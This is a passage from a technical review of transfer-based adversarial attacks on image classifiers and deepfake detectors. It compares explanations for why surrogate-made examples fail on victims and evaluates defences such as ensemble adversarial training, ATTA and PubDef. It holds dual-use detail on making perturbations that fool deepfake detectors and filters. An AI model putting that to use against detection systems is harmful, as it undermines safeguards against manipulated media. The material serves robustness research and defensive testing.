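When an adversarial example fools the surrogate but not the victim, each explanation implies a different fix. If the attack merely stopped too early, perturbing the example further in the same direction should be enough. If the direction is wrong, the attacker needs a surrogate with a different gradient. If the attack overfitted to the surrogate, smoothing the surrogate or the attack should help. If the two models use different features, smoothing will do little, because the attacker needs a surrogate that has learned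 the victim's features.

### Too short or in the wrong direction

In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) separated a perturbation's length from its direction. They attacked a surrogate, kept only the direction $u$ of the resulting perturbation, and searched for the shortest length that changed the victim's answer:

$$d = \min\{\lambda : f_v(x + \lambda u) \neq y\}$$

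They scaled $u$ so that $d$ is the root-mean-square change per colour value, where colour values run from 0 to 255. They did this for 100 photographs and 48 ImageNet models, each model serving as both surrogate and victim. Plotting the victim success rate against $d$ makes the comparison fair to attacks that use less of their budget.

At a given perturbation size, the attacks succeeded about equally often whether their budget was 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. On average, then, a larger budget helped only by letting them go further, not by leading them to a better direction. This supports the simplest part of Yang and colleagues' view, that examples stop short of the victim's boundary. It is also evidence against the idea that an attack overfits more when it has a larger budget, although it doesn't test whether extra steps cause overfitting.

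However, the distances were often very large. With CoatLite-small, a vision transformer, as the victim, a direct attack reached a 50% success rate at a perturbation size of 0.19. An attack that could only query the victim needed 9.7, and attacks from almost half of the surrogates needed even more. A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can't be larger than 8, so it can't reach those sizes.

The ratio of 9.7 to 0.19 is about 51, close to the 50 that the linear formula gives for the ImageNet networks in the 2016 experiments. The match is partly luck, since the networks were different and the formula shouldn't hold over such distances. But the match suggests that nearly perpendicular gradients are enough to explain distances of roughly this size.

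The choice of surrogate also makes a large difference for a single photograph. With a picture of a tram, fooling DPN92, a convolutional network, took a perturbation of size 6.9 in the best surrogate's direction, 33.3 in a randomly chosen surrogate's direction, and 128.7 in the worst surrogate's direction, which ruins the picture. Almost any failed example would work if the attacker could extend the perturbation far enough, so saying that it was too short explains little unless the extra distance is small. The gradient view explains more here because it accounts for why the distance varies so much between surrogates.

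Maho and colleagues summarize each attack with a score based on average sizes:

$$T = \frac{\bar d_{query} - \bar d_{transfer}}{\bar d_{query} - \bar d_{direct}}$$

A score of 1 means the transferred perturbations are as short as those of a direct attack, and 0 means they are as long as those of the query-only attack. Even with the best surrogate for every photograph, PGD scored only 0.29. DI, the random-resizing attack, scored 0.52. Because the score compares lengths, DI's advantage can't come from using more of a fixed budget, so its directions must be better. But when a small perturbation was enough to fool the victim, some ordinary direct attacks needed an even smaller one than DI. This fits the earlier finding that attacks designed to avoid overfitting help less at small budgets.

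The ImageNet results in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* seem to include both kinds of failure. Raising the budget above 4/255 helped OPS far more than PGD, so probably many of OPS's perturbations at 4/255 failed only because they were too small, while most of PGD's pointed in a poor direction.

### Models that differ only in their starting weights

The simplest version of the feature view predicts almost no gap between two models with the same architecture and training data, because they should learn much the same features. Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested this in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* They trained 101 copies of VGG19 on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, and used one as the surrogate and the other 100 as victims. Adversarial examples made using the surrogate fooled the victims 36% of the time on average. Every example fooled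 the surrogate by construction, so the gap was 64 percentage points.

Their attack probably makes this gap larger than it would be at a fixed budget, because it moves along the surrogate's boundary and leaves each example very close to it. Tramèr and colleagues found that such examples transfer badly. Crawford and colleagues found that examples with little effect on other copies of a CIFAR-10 network were common at a budget of 1/255 but almost absent at 8/255. So differences in starting weights alone can cause a large gap, but perhaps only when the perturbation is small.

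In a further experiment, Katzir and Elovici added a second surrogate, bringing the total to 102 networks. They made 10,000 examples on each surrogate, using the same photographs and attack settings, and compared each matching pair of examples on every victim. They counted the results as the same if both examples fooled the victim or neither did. The results were the same 80% of the time for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer, which here means that the victim also gave the surrogate's wrong answer. In most of these cases, neither example fooled the victim. When Katzir and Elovici dropped the examples that had fooled no victim, the rates fell to 27% and 14%.

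For untargeted transfer, these percentages imply that in about 73 of every 100 comparisons, the examples failed on every victim. In the other 27, the two surrogates' results matched about 7 times and differed 20 times. If both examples succeeded in all 7 matches, each surrogate succeeded about 17 times in 100. If those successes were independent, both would have succeeded together only about 3 times in 100. The surrogates therefore shared some weaknesses, but when one produced a successful example, the other usually didn't.

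Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will fool a particular victim, but their own figures suggest otherwise, at least for victims of the same design. In the experiment with one surrogate, an example fooled 36% of the 100 victims on average, with a standard deviation of 45 points across examples. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 48 points. If the reported 45 is right, most examples fooled either nearly all of the victims or nearly none, and two randomly chosen victims would have given different results on only about 6% of examples. An attacker could then train a few more models of the same design and test each example on them first.

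Maho and colleagues tried something similar with ImageNet models of different architectures. For each photograph, without querying the victim, they chose the surrogate whose perturbation worked best on the attacker's other models. DI's average score was −0.16 with a random surrogate and 0.38 with the chosen one.

The experiments on copies are the strongest evidence for the overfitting view, since many examples seem to exploit something that only one copy has. The bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe fit these results equally well. The results don't rule out a role for features in other pairs of models, but they show that a gap between surrogate and victim can arise even when both have the same training data and architecture.

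Katzir and Elovici's MNIST results also point to the victim's own fragility. Their examples fooled random forests 74% of the time but fooled other copies of the surrogate, a convolutional network, only 8% of the time, even though a copy has far more in common with the surrogate than a random forest does. So a high victim success rate doesn't have to mean that the two models are alike. Fragile thresholds like the one in Demontis and colleagues' decision tree could explain the high rate for random forests.

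### Robust victims or poorly matched surrogates

A low victim success rate could mean that the victim is robust, or that the perturbations made on the surrogate missed the victim's weak points. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) provide good evidence on this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* Deepfake detectors classify a picture of a face as authentic or as made or altered by AI. The researchers trained 60 of them, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then perturbed 2,000 fake images with a budget of 8/255 to make each detector classify them as authentic.

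AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, fooled the surrogate detector it had access to on 99.78% of images and the other detectors on 7.21% on average. The same 60 detectors served as surrogates and victims, so the victims were almost never robust to a direct attack. The examples made using a surrogate usually didn't exploit the weaknesses that a direct attack on the victim would have found.

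Mamede and colleagues then pooled the surrogates. For each image and victim, they counted a success if any of the examples from the other 59 detectors fooled the victim. The average success rate rose to 91.90%. This is an upper bound for an attacker who sends one of those 59 examples, because the attacker doesn't know beforehand which ones will fool the victim. To match it, the attacker would have to guess the right surrogate for every image or try the examples on the victim one after another.

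Many attempts can produce a high pooled rate even if each is unlikely to succeed. If every example had an independent 7.21% chance of success, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 59 succeeded. The pooled rate therefore shows that, for most images, at least one other detector's gradients produced a successful perturbation, but not that any single detector was a good surrogate.

Mamede and colleagues also tried a stricter pool that left out surrogates with the victim's architecture and those whose training set contained all of the victim's fake images. The pooled rate for AutoAttack fell to 29.71%. This pool has only 30 or 40 surrogates, depending on the victim, but having fewer attempts can't explain most of the fall. With 30 independent attempts, each with a 7.21% chance of success, at least one would still succeed 89% of the time. The excluded surrogates must therefore have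 contributed many of the successes.

To find out what makes a surrogate a good match, Mamede and colleagues compared surrogate-victim pairs that shared a property with pairs that didn't, holding the other properties fixed. They tested AutoAttack and CW-EOT, an attack that builds perturbations to keep working under small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise. The table gives the increase in the victim success rate, in percentage points.

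| Property that surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

With AutoAttack, the architecture matters most, whereas with CW-EOT, pretraining and training images matter more. This may be because CW-EOT averages over random transformations, which stops the attack from relying on details of one network's loss and makes it rely on patterns the network learned from its data. If so, overfitting to the surrogate hides the effect of shared features unless the attack averages over transformations. But the two attacks also optimize different objectives, so the transformations may not fully explain the difference.

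CW-EOT transferred better overall, but its average success rate was 19.52% on victims and 99.96% on surrogates, a gap of about 80 percentage points. The strong effects of pretraining and training images support the feature explanation. The gradient explanation may account for the same results, but Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients. They also trained each detector only once, so some of the apparent effect of architecture or data could come from the starting weights.

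### Removing one supposed cause at 4/255

If one of the four causes produced most of the gap, removing that cause should close most of it. At 4/255, nothing researchers have tried does this for ordinary ImageNet models with different architectures. Confidence and temperature scaling removed only about a tenth to a fifth of the gap even at 8/255. Flat surrogates removed more at 4/255, but mostly when the victim shared their architecture. The most successful single-surrogate attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities*, OPS, fooled ConvNeXt-B on 21.8% of images at 4/255 and ViT-B on only 8.2%.

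Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 that allow a finer comparison, because some kinds of training made the surrogate smoother without aligning its gradients more closely with the victim's. For their ResNet-18 surrogates and a VGG16 victim, the table gives the average cosine similarity between the two models' gradients and PGD's success rate on the victim in percent.

| Training of the surrogate | Gradient similarity | 4/255 | 8/255 |
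|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 |
| Penalty on the loss's input gradient | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 |
| Penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the weights | 0.153 | 52.5 | 87.1 |
| SAM with penalty on the loss's input gradient | 0.153 | 58.2 | 95.5 |
| Penalty on the logits' input gradients | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 |
| SAM with penalty on the logits' input gradients | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 |

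Penalizing the loss's input gradient made the surrogate much smoother and raised the success rate at 4/255 by 13 points, but left the similarity almost unchanged. The linear formula doesn't predict this gain, since the average angle hardly changed and the length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. Part of the gap at 4/255 therefore seems to come from how the surrogate's gradient changes as the attack alters the image, which is what the overfitting view would suggest.

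Among the six regularized surrogates, the success rate at 4/255 mostly rises with gradient similarity. It is between 52% and 58% at the lowest similarities and 70% at the highest. At 8/255 the success rate does not rise with similarity, and the surrogate with the lowest similarity does almost as well as SAM. So gradient direction matters more at the smaller budget, and smoothness alone produces most of the gain at the larger one.

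This comparison supports a combination of the gradient and overfitting views for CIFAR-10. The best surrogate raised the average success rate over all four victims at 4/255 from 55% to 81%. If the examples nearly always fooled the surrogate, this closed more than half of the gap. On ImageNette, the average was still only 33% after the same training. The remaining gap may come from different features, but better gradients might reduce it further.

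The sensitivity maps from *Shared Vulnerabilities* also fit the gradient view. The maps had almost no similarity between two ordinary ImageNet models, or between an ordinary model and a robust one. Maps of robust models were positively similar, and PGD transferred better between those models once the researchers corrected for how hard each victim was to fool directly. This is a correlation, and adversarial training changes features as well as gradients.

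### An experiment that would decide more

Maho and colleagues measured how far a perturbation must go to fool a model, but not the angle between the surrogate's and victim's gradients. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured average angles, which can hide large differences between images. A better experiment would record the margins, the gradients, and the success rates on both surrogate and victim for the same images and pairs of models, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

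The researchers could then predict the gap from the unperturbed photographs alone. Let $q$ be the signs of the surrogate's input gradient, which is the direction of an FGSM attack. For each model $k$, whether surrogate or victim, the predicted crossing budget is

$$r_k = \min_{c \neq y} \frac{z_y^k - z_c^k}{q \cdot \nabla_x\left(z_c^k - z_y^k\right)}$$

The numerator is the gap between the true class's logit and that of wrong class $c$, and the denominator is how fast that gap shrinks as the image moves along $q$. The minimum covers only the classes whose gap shrinks. If there are none, the formula predicts that the attack will fail at every budget. Using logits lets the formula handle more than two classes.

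The share of photographs with $r_s \le \varepsilon$ minus the share with $r_v \le \varepsilon$ is the predicted gap $\hat G(\varepsilon)$. If $G(\varepsilon)$ is the measured gap, what is left over is

$$R(\varepsilon) = G(\varepsilon) - \hat G(\varepsilon)$$

The researchers should run both FGSM and PGD. If $R$ is close to zero for both at 1/255 and 2/255, differences in direction and margin explain the gap at those budgets, and repeated steps add nothing. If $R$ is close to zero for FGSM but clearly positive for PGD, and PGD also does worse on the victim, the extra steps are overfitting the surrogate. (PGD can also widen the gap just by fooling the surrogate more often, so the two success rates need separate checks.)

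At 8/255 and 16/255, $R$ may well be negative. If different models' boundaries are usually as close together as they were for the photograph of the anemone fish, the formula will predict too few successes on the victim at large budgets, and the gap between surrogate and victim will close at a smaller budget than expected from the angle. Rescaling each perturbation, as Maho and colleagues did, would show how many of the failures at 4/255 would have succeeded with a slightly longer perturbation.

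The tests should include surrogate-victim pairs that differ only in their starting weights, only in their architecture or only in their training images. If pairs with the same training images have a smaller measured gap than other pairs with the same predicted gap, shared features must matter in some way that the gradients at the original photograph don't capture. If their measured gap is no smaller, features could still explain why the gradients differ, but only a test such as relabelling could show whether they do.

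The bump and fuzzy-domain explanations need separate tests. To test for bumps, the researchers could replace each gradient in the formula with its average over slightly noisy copies of the photograph. If the prediction improves, bumps were distorting the gradient from the start. To test Yang and colleagues' formal claim, the researchers could take examples with the same predicted crossing budget for the victim and check whether the surrogate's true-class logit still predicts which ones succeed. If it doesn't, the logit adds no predictive information beyond the margins and gradients.

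The experiment would need perhaps 5,000 photographs, because 500 would give too few successful attacks on the victim models at the smallest budgets. Gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take a lot of computation, but the researchers could probably limit the formula to the ten or so wrong classes with the largest logits and check the other classes on a small sample of photographs.

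## What the gap means for training and testing robust models

Defenders use adversarial examples to train and test models, and they often build those examples on a surrogate. Examples that fool the surrogate but not the victim are less useful for training the victim, and testing with them makes the victim look more robust than it is.

### A weaker training signal

A training example is useful to the extent that it raises the victim's loss. By Demontis and colleagues' formula, a small perturbation along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by only $\cos\theta$ times as much as the victim's own worst-case perturbation of the same size. The surrogate's example is therefore about as strong as the victim's own worst-case example at a smaller budget:

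$$\varepsilon_{\text{equivalent}} = \varepsilon \cos\theta = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.25 = \frac{2}{255}$$

Strictly, the cosine applies to an ℓ2 budget, so 8/255 here is the root-mean-square change per colour value. To get the same factor of one quarter under an ℓ∞ budget, the two models' slopes would need to have the same sign on colour values that account for 62.5% of the victim's total absolute slope. For two ordinary ImageNet networks with a cosine of 0.02, an ℓ2 budget of 8/255 on the surrogate is equivalent to 0.16/255 on the victim, which is less than the smallest change to a colour value that an 8-bit image file can store.

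The surrogate's examples also cover only one direction. Suppose training on them made the victim completely insensitive to the surrogate's direction and changed nothing else. The rest of the victim's gradient would still have length

$$\sqrt{1 - \cos^2\theta}\;\|g_v\|_2 = 0.97\,\|g_v\|_2$$

A direct attack at 8/255 would still raise the loss 97% as much as before. If the training examples came from the victim, the next round of examples would use these remaining directions, and training would penalize them too. A fixed surrogate keeps producing the same examples. Real training is more complicated, because the surrogate's gradient varies between images and the loss is nonlinear, but the calculation suggests how a model can withstand transferred examples and still fail under direct attack.

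An example that doesn't fool the victim can still be useful for training it, because training uses the loss, not the success rate. Suppose the victim gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ of 91% on the clean photograph and 70% on the perturbed one. The attack fails because the victim's answer is still right, but the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.36, and the size of its gradient with respect to the correct logit, $1 - p_y$, rises from 0.09 to 0.30. The success rate on the victim therefore understates how useful the examples are for training, especially at small budgets. However, an example contributes almost nothing if the victim still gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%.

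### Models that learn to weaken their own examples

Building adversarial examples on the model being trained makes them stronger, but it also means the model's parameters affect the attack as well as its predictions. If the attack takes only one step, training can reduce error on these examples either by making the model robust or by making its loss so curved near the training images that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation.

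*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found the second outcome in an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on its own one-step examples. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients' average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they hadn't vanished, but they no longer pointed in a useful direction for the one-step attack.

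At a budget of 16/256, this model misclassified 26.6% of its own one-step examples, not much more than the 22.0% of clean images it got wrong. It misclassified 36.3% of the examples built on an ordinary Inception v4, a reversal of the usual gap. Using half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient raised the error rate on the model's own examples to 64.8%.

Later work calls a sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Starting from a random point only delayed the collapse, from the 20th epoch to the 70th, in the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022).

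A separate surrogate prevents the problem because training can't change the surrogate's parameters. In ensemble adversarial training, half of each batch is one-step adversarial examples. Their source switches at random between the current model and a few fixed, pretrained models. The table gives ImageNet error rates in percent at a perturbation budget of 16/256. The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 attacks built on models not used in training.

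| Network and source of its training examples | Clean images | Own one-step examples | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, itself and two fixed models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, itself and three fixed models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, none | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
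| Inception-ResNet v2, itself | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, itself and two fixed models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The fixed models reduced errors under transferred attacks, and the one-step attack's loss on the Inception v3 networks rose back to 13–18% of the iterative attack's loss. Adding a third fixed model lowered the transferred error rate by only 0.6 points and raised the error rate on the network's own examples by 13 points, because the network saw fewer of those in training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* concludes that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the model in training, and little from the variety of surrogates.

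The Inception-ResNet v2 also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences against transferred examples, with 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of images. But the method gives almost no protection against direct iterative attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) report in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that an Inception v3 trained this way had 1.3% accuracy under the strongest direct attack they tried.

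The theory behind ensemble adversarial training bounds the error on a future transferred attack only if that attack isn't much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. Kannan and colleagues found a much stronger transfer attack, which cut the defended model's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. They built the examples on a surrogate they had trained on multi-step attacks, with an added penalty that kept its logits similar on the clean and perturbed versions of each image. Earlier tests had used only surrogates with ordinary, one-step or two-step training, which Kannan and colleagues think is why the weakness went unnoticed. Dong and colleagues had also shown that examples built with a momentum method on several surrogates at once could fool adversarially trained models.

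A surrogate doesn't have to be very robust to be this effective. Kannan and colleagues reported that their method kept 27.9% accuracy under direct attack, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported that a stronger direct attack at 16/255 reduced the accuracy of a model trained with it to 0.6%. This is at least consistent with the finding that attacks transfer best from slightly robust surrogates.

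### Reusing perturbations from earlier epochs

If a distant surrogate gives a weak signal, a defender can use the closest one available, which is the victim as it was an epoch earlier. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) saved copies of a network from the three epochs before the last. Adversarial examples built on those copies caused nearly as many errors on the final network as on the copies, with a ratio above 0.93. The ratio was lower for networks trained the same way from other random seeds.

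The ATTA training method stores the perturbation for each training image and starts the next epoch's attack from it, so one step per epoch adds up to a long attack. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, the accumulated perturbations raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step PGD attack. Training usually crops and flips each image at random, so ATTA has to undo these changes on the perturbation before storing it to keep it lined up with the image. The network also changes so much early in training that old perturbations become useless, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them every ten epochs.

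The table compares ATTA with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, 1 step | 93.2 | 22.3 | 435 |
| Fresh, 10 steps | 87.5 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| Reused, 1 step | 85.7 | 51.0 | 134 |
| Reused, 10 steps | 83.8 | 54.3 | 690 |

With reuse, one step per epoch gave slightly more robustness than ten fresh steps, in a fifteenth of the time. Reuse can't account for all the time saved. One fresh step should take about as long as one reused step, but the run with one fresh step per epoch took more than three times as long as the run with one reused step, so it probably ran for more epochs. The different schedule may also have affected the accuracy figures.

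Unlike ensemble adversarial training, ATTA produces some robustness to direct attack. It always computes the last step on the current network, so the examples follow that network's weak points as they change instead of relying on transfer alone. Other methods that need little compute seem to do about as well. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* describes ATTA's robust accuracy as comparable to that of one-step training from a random start.

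### Training against public models

A defender who expects attackers to use public models as surrogates can train against those same models. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who has every public model for the task but can't train a new one, see the victim's parameters or query the victim many times. They argue that a company can block other attacks by keeping its parameters secret and limiting queries, but that neither measure stops an attacker from submitting a single image crafted on a public model.

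For CIFAR-10 they trained the victim on PGD examples from four public models: an ordinary one, one hardened against ℓ∞ attacks, one hardened against ℓ2 attacks, and one hardened against corruptions such as noise and blur. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they left out the ℓ2 model, because public ones are hard to find. They then ran 11 attacks on each of 24 public models and recorded the victim's accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. The table gives accuracies in percent.

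| Data set | Victim | Clean images | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best adversarially trained | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | 81.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Best adversarially trained | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Best adversarially trained | 63.0 | 36.2 |
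| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef keeps nearly all of the undefended model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The undefended models have zero accuracy under transfer attacks, which is surprisingly low, perhaps because one of the 24 surrogates was almost identical to the victim. The comparison with adversarially trained models favours PubDef because it was trained on the kind of attack used in the test, while they were trained against direct attacks. A direct PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero, as expected if its training removed only the weaknesses it shares with public models.

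More surprisingly, the protection extends well beyond the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy was 90.3% on the four attacks it had trained on and 88.6% on the worst of the other 260. On ImageNet, it fell further, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Yet the perturbations from different public models aren't very similar. Even within the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups, where they were most alike, the average cosine similarity was only 0.23 to 0.24.

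Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable perturbations lie in a small set of directions that a few surrogates can cover. Low cosine similarities don't rule this out, because the victim has to withstand only the part of each perturbation that affects other models, and training against a few surrogates may be enough for that.

The choice of surrogates mattered more than their number. Training against 8, 12 or all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by only about a point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. Leaving out the ℓ2 model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the one hardened against corruptions lowered it by 31.7. The researchers could generate the training examples once and reuse them, so 50 epochs took about as long as 26 epochs of ordinary adversarial training.

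The defence depends on blocking other routes of attack. The Square attack, using 1,000 queries, cut a PubDef model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy under that attack to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of an adversarially trained model with the same noise, but clean accuracy fell to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues also concede that a well-funded attacker might get round the defence by training a private surrogate.

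### Several surrogates and a new data set

PubDef's training and test images came from the same data sets. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five deepfake detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos. They tested the detectors on held-out videos from that collection and also on a different data set, Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from another face-swapping method. A fifth of the training images were adversarial, with a budget of 9/255. The researchers made these with PGD alone or with PGD, FGSM and FPBA (which also alters an image's frequency content), using either a detector of the same design or detectors of several designs.

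The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that the detectors got wrong. "Same design" means the test examples came from an undefended copy of the detector being tested.

| Training examples | Familiar data, same design | Familiar data, other designs | New data, same design | New data, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, one surrogate | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
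| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| Three attacks, one surrogate | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Three attacks, several surrogates | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On familiar data, using several surrogates helped most against examples from other designs, cutting the error rate from 34.2% to 14.4% with PGD training. On new data, the benefit of adversarial training almost disappeared, and most of the adversarially trained detectors in the table did slightly worse than those with no adversarial training. FGSM training with a single surrogate was worse still, raising the error rate on same-design examples from 53.0% to 66.1%.

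The very low error rates on familiar data are little evidence of how well the retrained detectors would resist direct attacks. Serrano and colleagues built every test example on the original, undefended detectors, so the 1.1% error rate is for attacks on an older version of the model, made with methods included in the detector's training. An attacker with the retrained detector's parameters could build new examples against it. The detectors also seem to have learned to recognize particular attacks. After training on PGD examples alone, each misclassified at most 0.3% of same-design PGD examples, but between 7% and 43% of the FGSM ones.

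The figures for new data are also hard to interpret because some of the errors would have occurred without any attack. These detectors were much less accurate on clean Celeb-DF images than on familiar ones, and random guessing would give an error rate of about 50% on a balanced set. Counting only the images that each detector classified correctly before the attack would show whether adversarial training made the attacks more effective or merely failed to help.

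### Has a narrower gap improved training?

Papers on transfer often suggest that better transfer will lead to more robust models. Yang and colleagues, for example, begin by saying that people widely use adversarial examples to make models more robust, then present a method for narrowing the gap. But they measure only how often the attacks succeed. They don't train a model on the improved examples, so they don't show that a narrower gap helps training.

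PubDef suggests that training may not need more transferable examples. Its models were trained with plain PGD, without the refinements that help examples transfer, and they withstood attacks that had those refinements. More transferable examples might still have worked better, but PubDef can't settle this because Sitawarin and colleagues trained against several models with only one attack.

Improving the transfer of training examples can improve robustness to direct attacks, at least when the surrogate is an earlier version of the victim. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues switched off the step that aligns stored perturbations with cropped and flipped images. The perturbations then transferred less well from one epoch to the next, and the accuracy of the one-step version under PGD fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. With a different training loss, TRADES, it fell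 from 54.5% to 48.4%. But clean accuracy was 5 to 6 points higher without the alignment step, so the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may explain part of the difference.

There is reason to expect less from separate surrogates, because the defender has the victim's parameters and can attack it directly at the full 8/255. Even if a better attack doubled the cosine from 0.25 to 0.5, surrogate examples at 8/255 would only be as strong as the victim's own worst-case examples at 4/255, up from 2/255. Surrogates are useful in training when direct attacks take too long to compute, when training on a one-step attack would lead the model to weaken the examples that attack produces, or when transferred examples are the main threat. Better transfer is clearly valuable for its own sake only in the last case.

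A fair test would train three copies of one network at the same perturbation budget. The first would train on PGD examples made on a surrogate, the second on examples from a more transferable attack on the same surrogate, and the third on PGD examples made on itself. Researchers would then test each copy against direct attacks and attacks made on surrogates not used in training. They should also match the average size of the perturbations, since some attacks use more of the budget than others.

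### What a low victim success rate leaves out

Testing has the opposite problem from training, because weak examples make a model look robust. By the same formula, a transfer test at 4/255 with a cosine of 0.02 is about as demanding as a direct attack at 0.08/255, so almost any accurate model should pass. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD examples at 4/255 fooled undefended victims only 2.8% of the time. A developer could add a defence that did nothing to one of those models and truthfully report 97% accuracy under attack.

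The developer can check for this by sending the same examples to an undefended model with the same architecture and training images. If the examples fool the undefended model about as rarely as the defended one, the test gives no evidence that the defence works. Pooling many surrogates, as Mamede and colleagues did, also makes the test harder to pass.

Testing the defended model also requires strong direct attacks, with many steps and several starting points. PubDef models have 88.6% accuracy under transfer attacks but 0% under direct PGD. Direct attacks can mislead too, as the one-step attack on the Inception v3 did, so *Ensemble Adversarial Training* advises researchers always to run both kinds. Comparing the results helps show whether the direct attack is strong enough. A well-optimized direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one at the same budget, and if it does worse,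 it has probably failed to find the model's weaknesses.

Testing at several budgets is better than testing at one, partly because the ranking of attacks can change between budgets. *Season* proposes a refinement to existing attacks. The refinement raised the average victim success rate by 0.4 points at 8/255 and lowered it by 0.6 points at 16/255 when added to the random-resizing attack on GoogLeNet. These differences are tiny, but so are many of the gains that papers report. A budget of zero also belongs in the series because it gives the error rate without an attack.

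At large budgets, some failures may come only from damage to the image, but a defender should care about those too. If people can still easily recognize a banned image after an attacker damages it, a filter that misses it has failed.

The attack's settings may need to change with the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that random resizing turned an ordinary surrogate's gradient towards directions that worked on the victim, but turned a robust surrogate's gradient away from them. A tester who switches to a robust surrogate and keeps the old settings could therefore underestimate the danger. The same experiments suggest that gradients on clean images are a poor basis for choosing a surrogate. Agreement between the two models' gradient signs on a clean image had almost no association (0.02) with whether resizing changed the result for that image, while their average agreement over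 the attack's ten steps had a clearer association (0.22).

### Defended surrogates and disclosure

Testing a defended model with only ordinary surrogates is probably the most common way to make it look safer than it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measured the effect with nine attacks and 181 models, using perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the victims' error rates rose, on average, above their rates on clean images.

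| Data set | Victims | Ordinary surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Against defended victims, defended surrogates were two to three times as effective as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the difference was larger for the best attacks, which a real attacker would use. The best attack from a defended surrogate raised the defended victims' error rate by 17.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the best from an ordinary surrogate. The conference version of *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* therefore urges researchers to include defended surrogates in their tests. Djilani and colleagues' ImageNet results support the same advice. Tests should also keep ordinary surrogates, since a defence can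 fail against them too.

If attackers do better when they match the victim's training, a defender might prefer not to say whether a model is defended. The researchers analyse this as a game in which each side chooses an ordinary or a defended model. With an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the victims' average error rates, in percent, were:

| Surrogate | Ordinary victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
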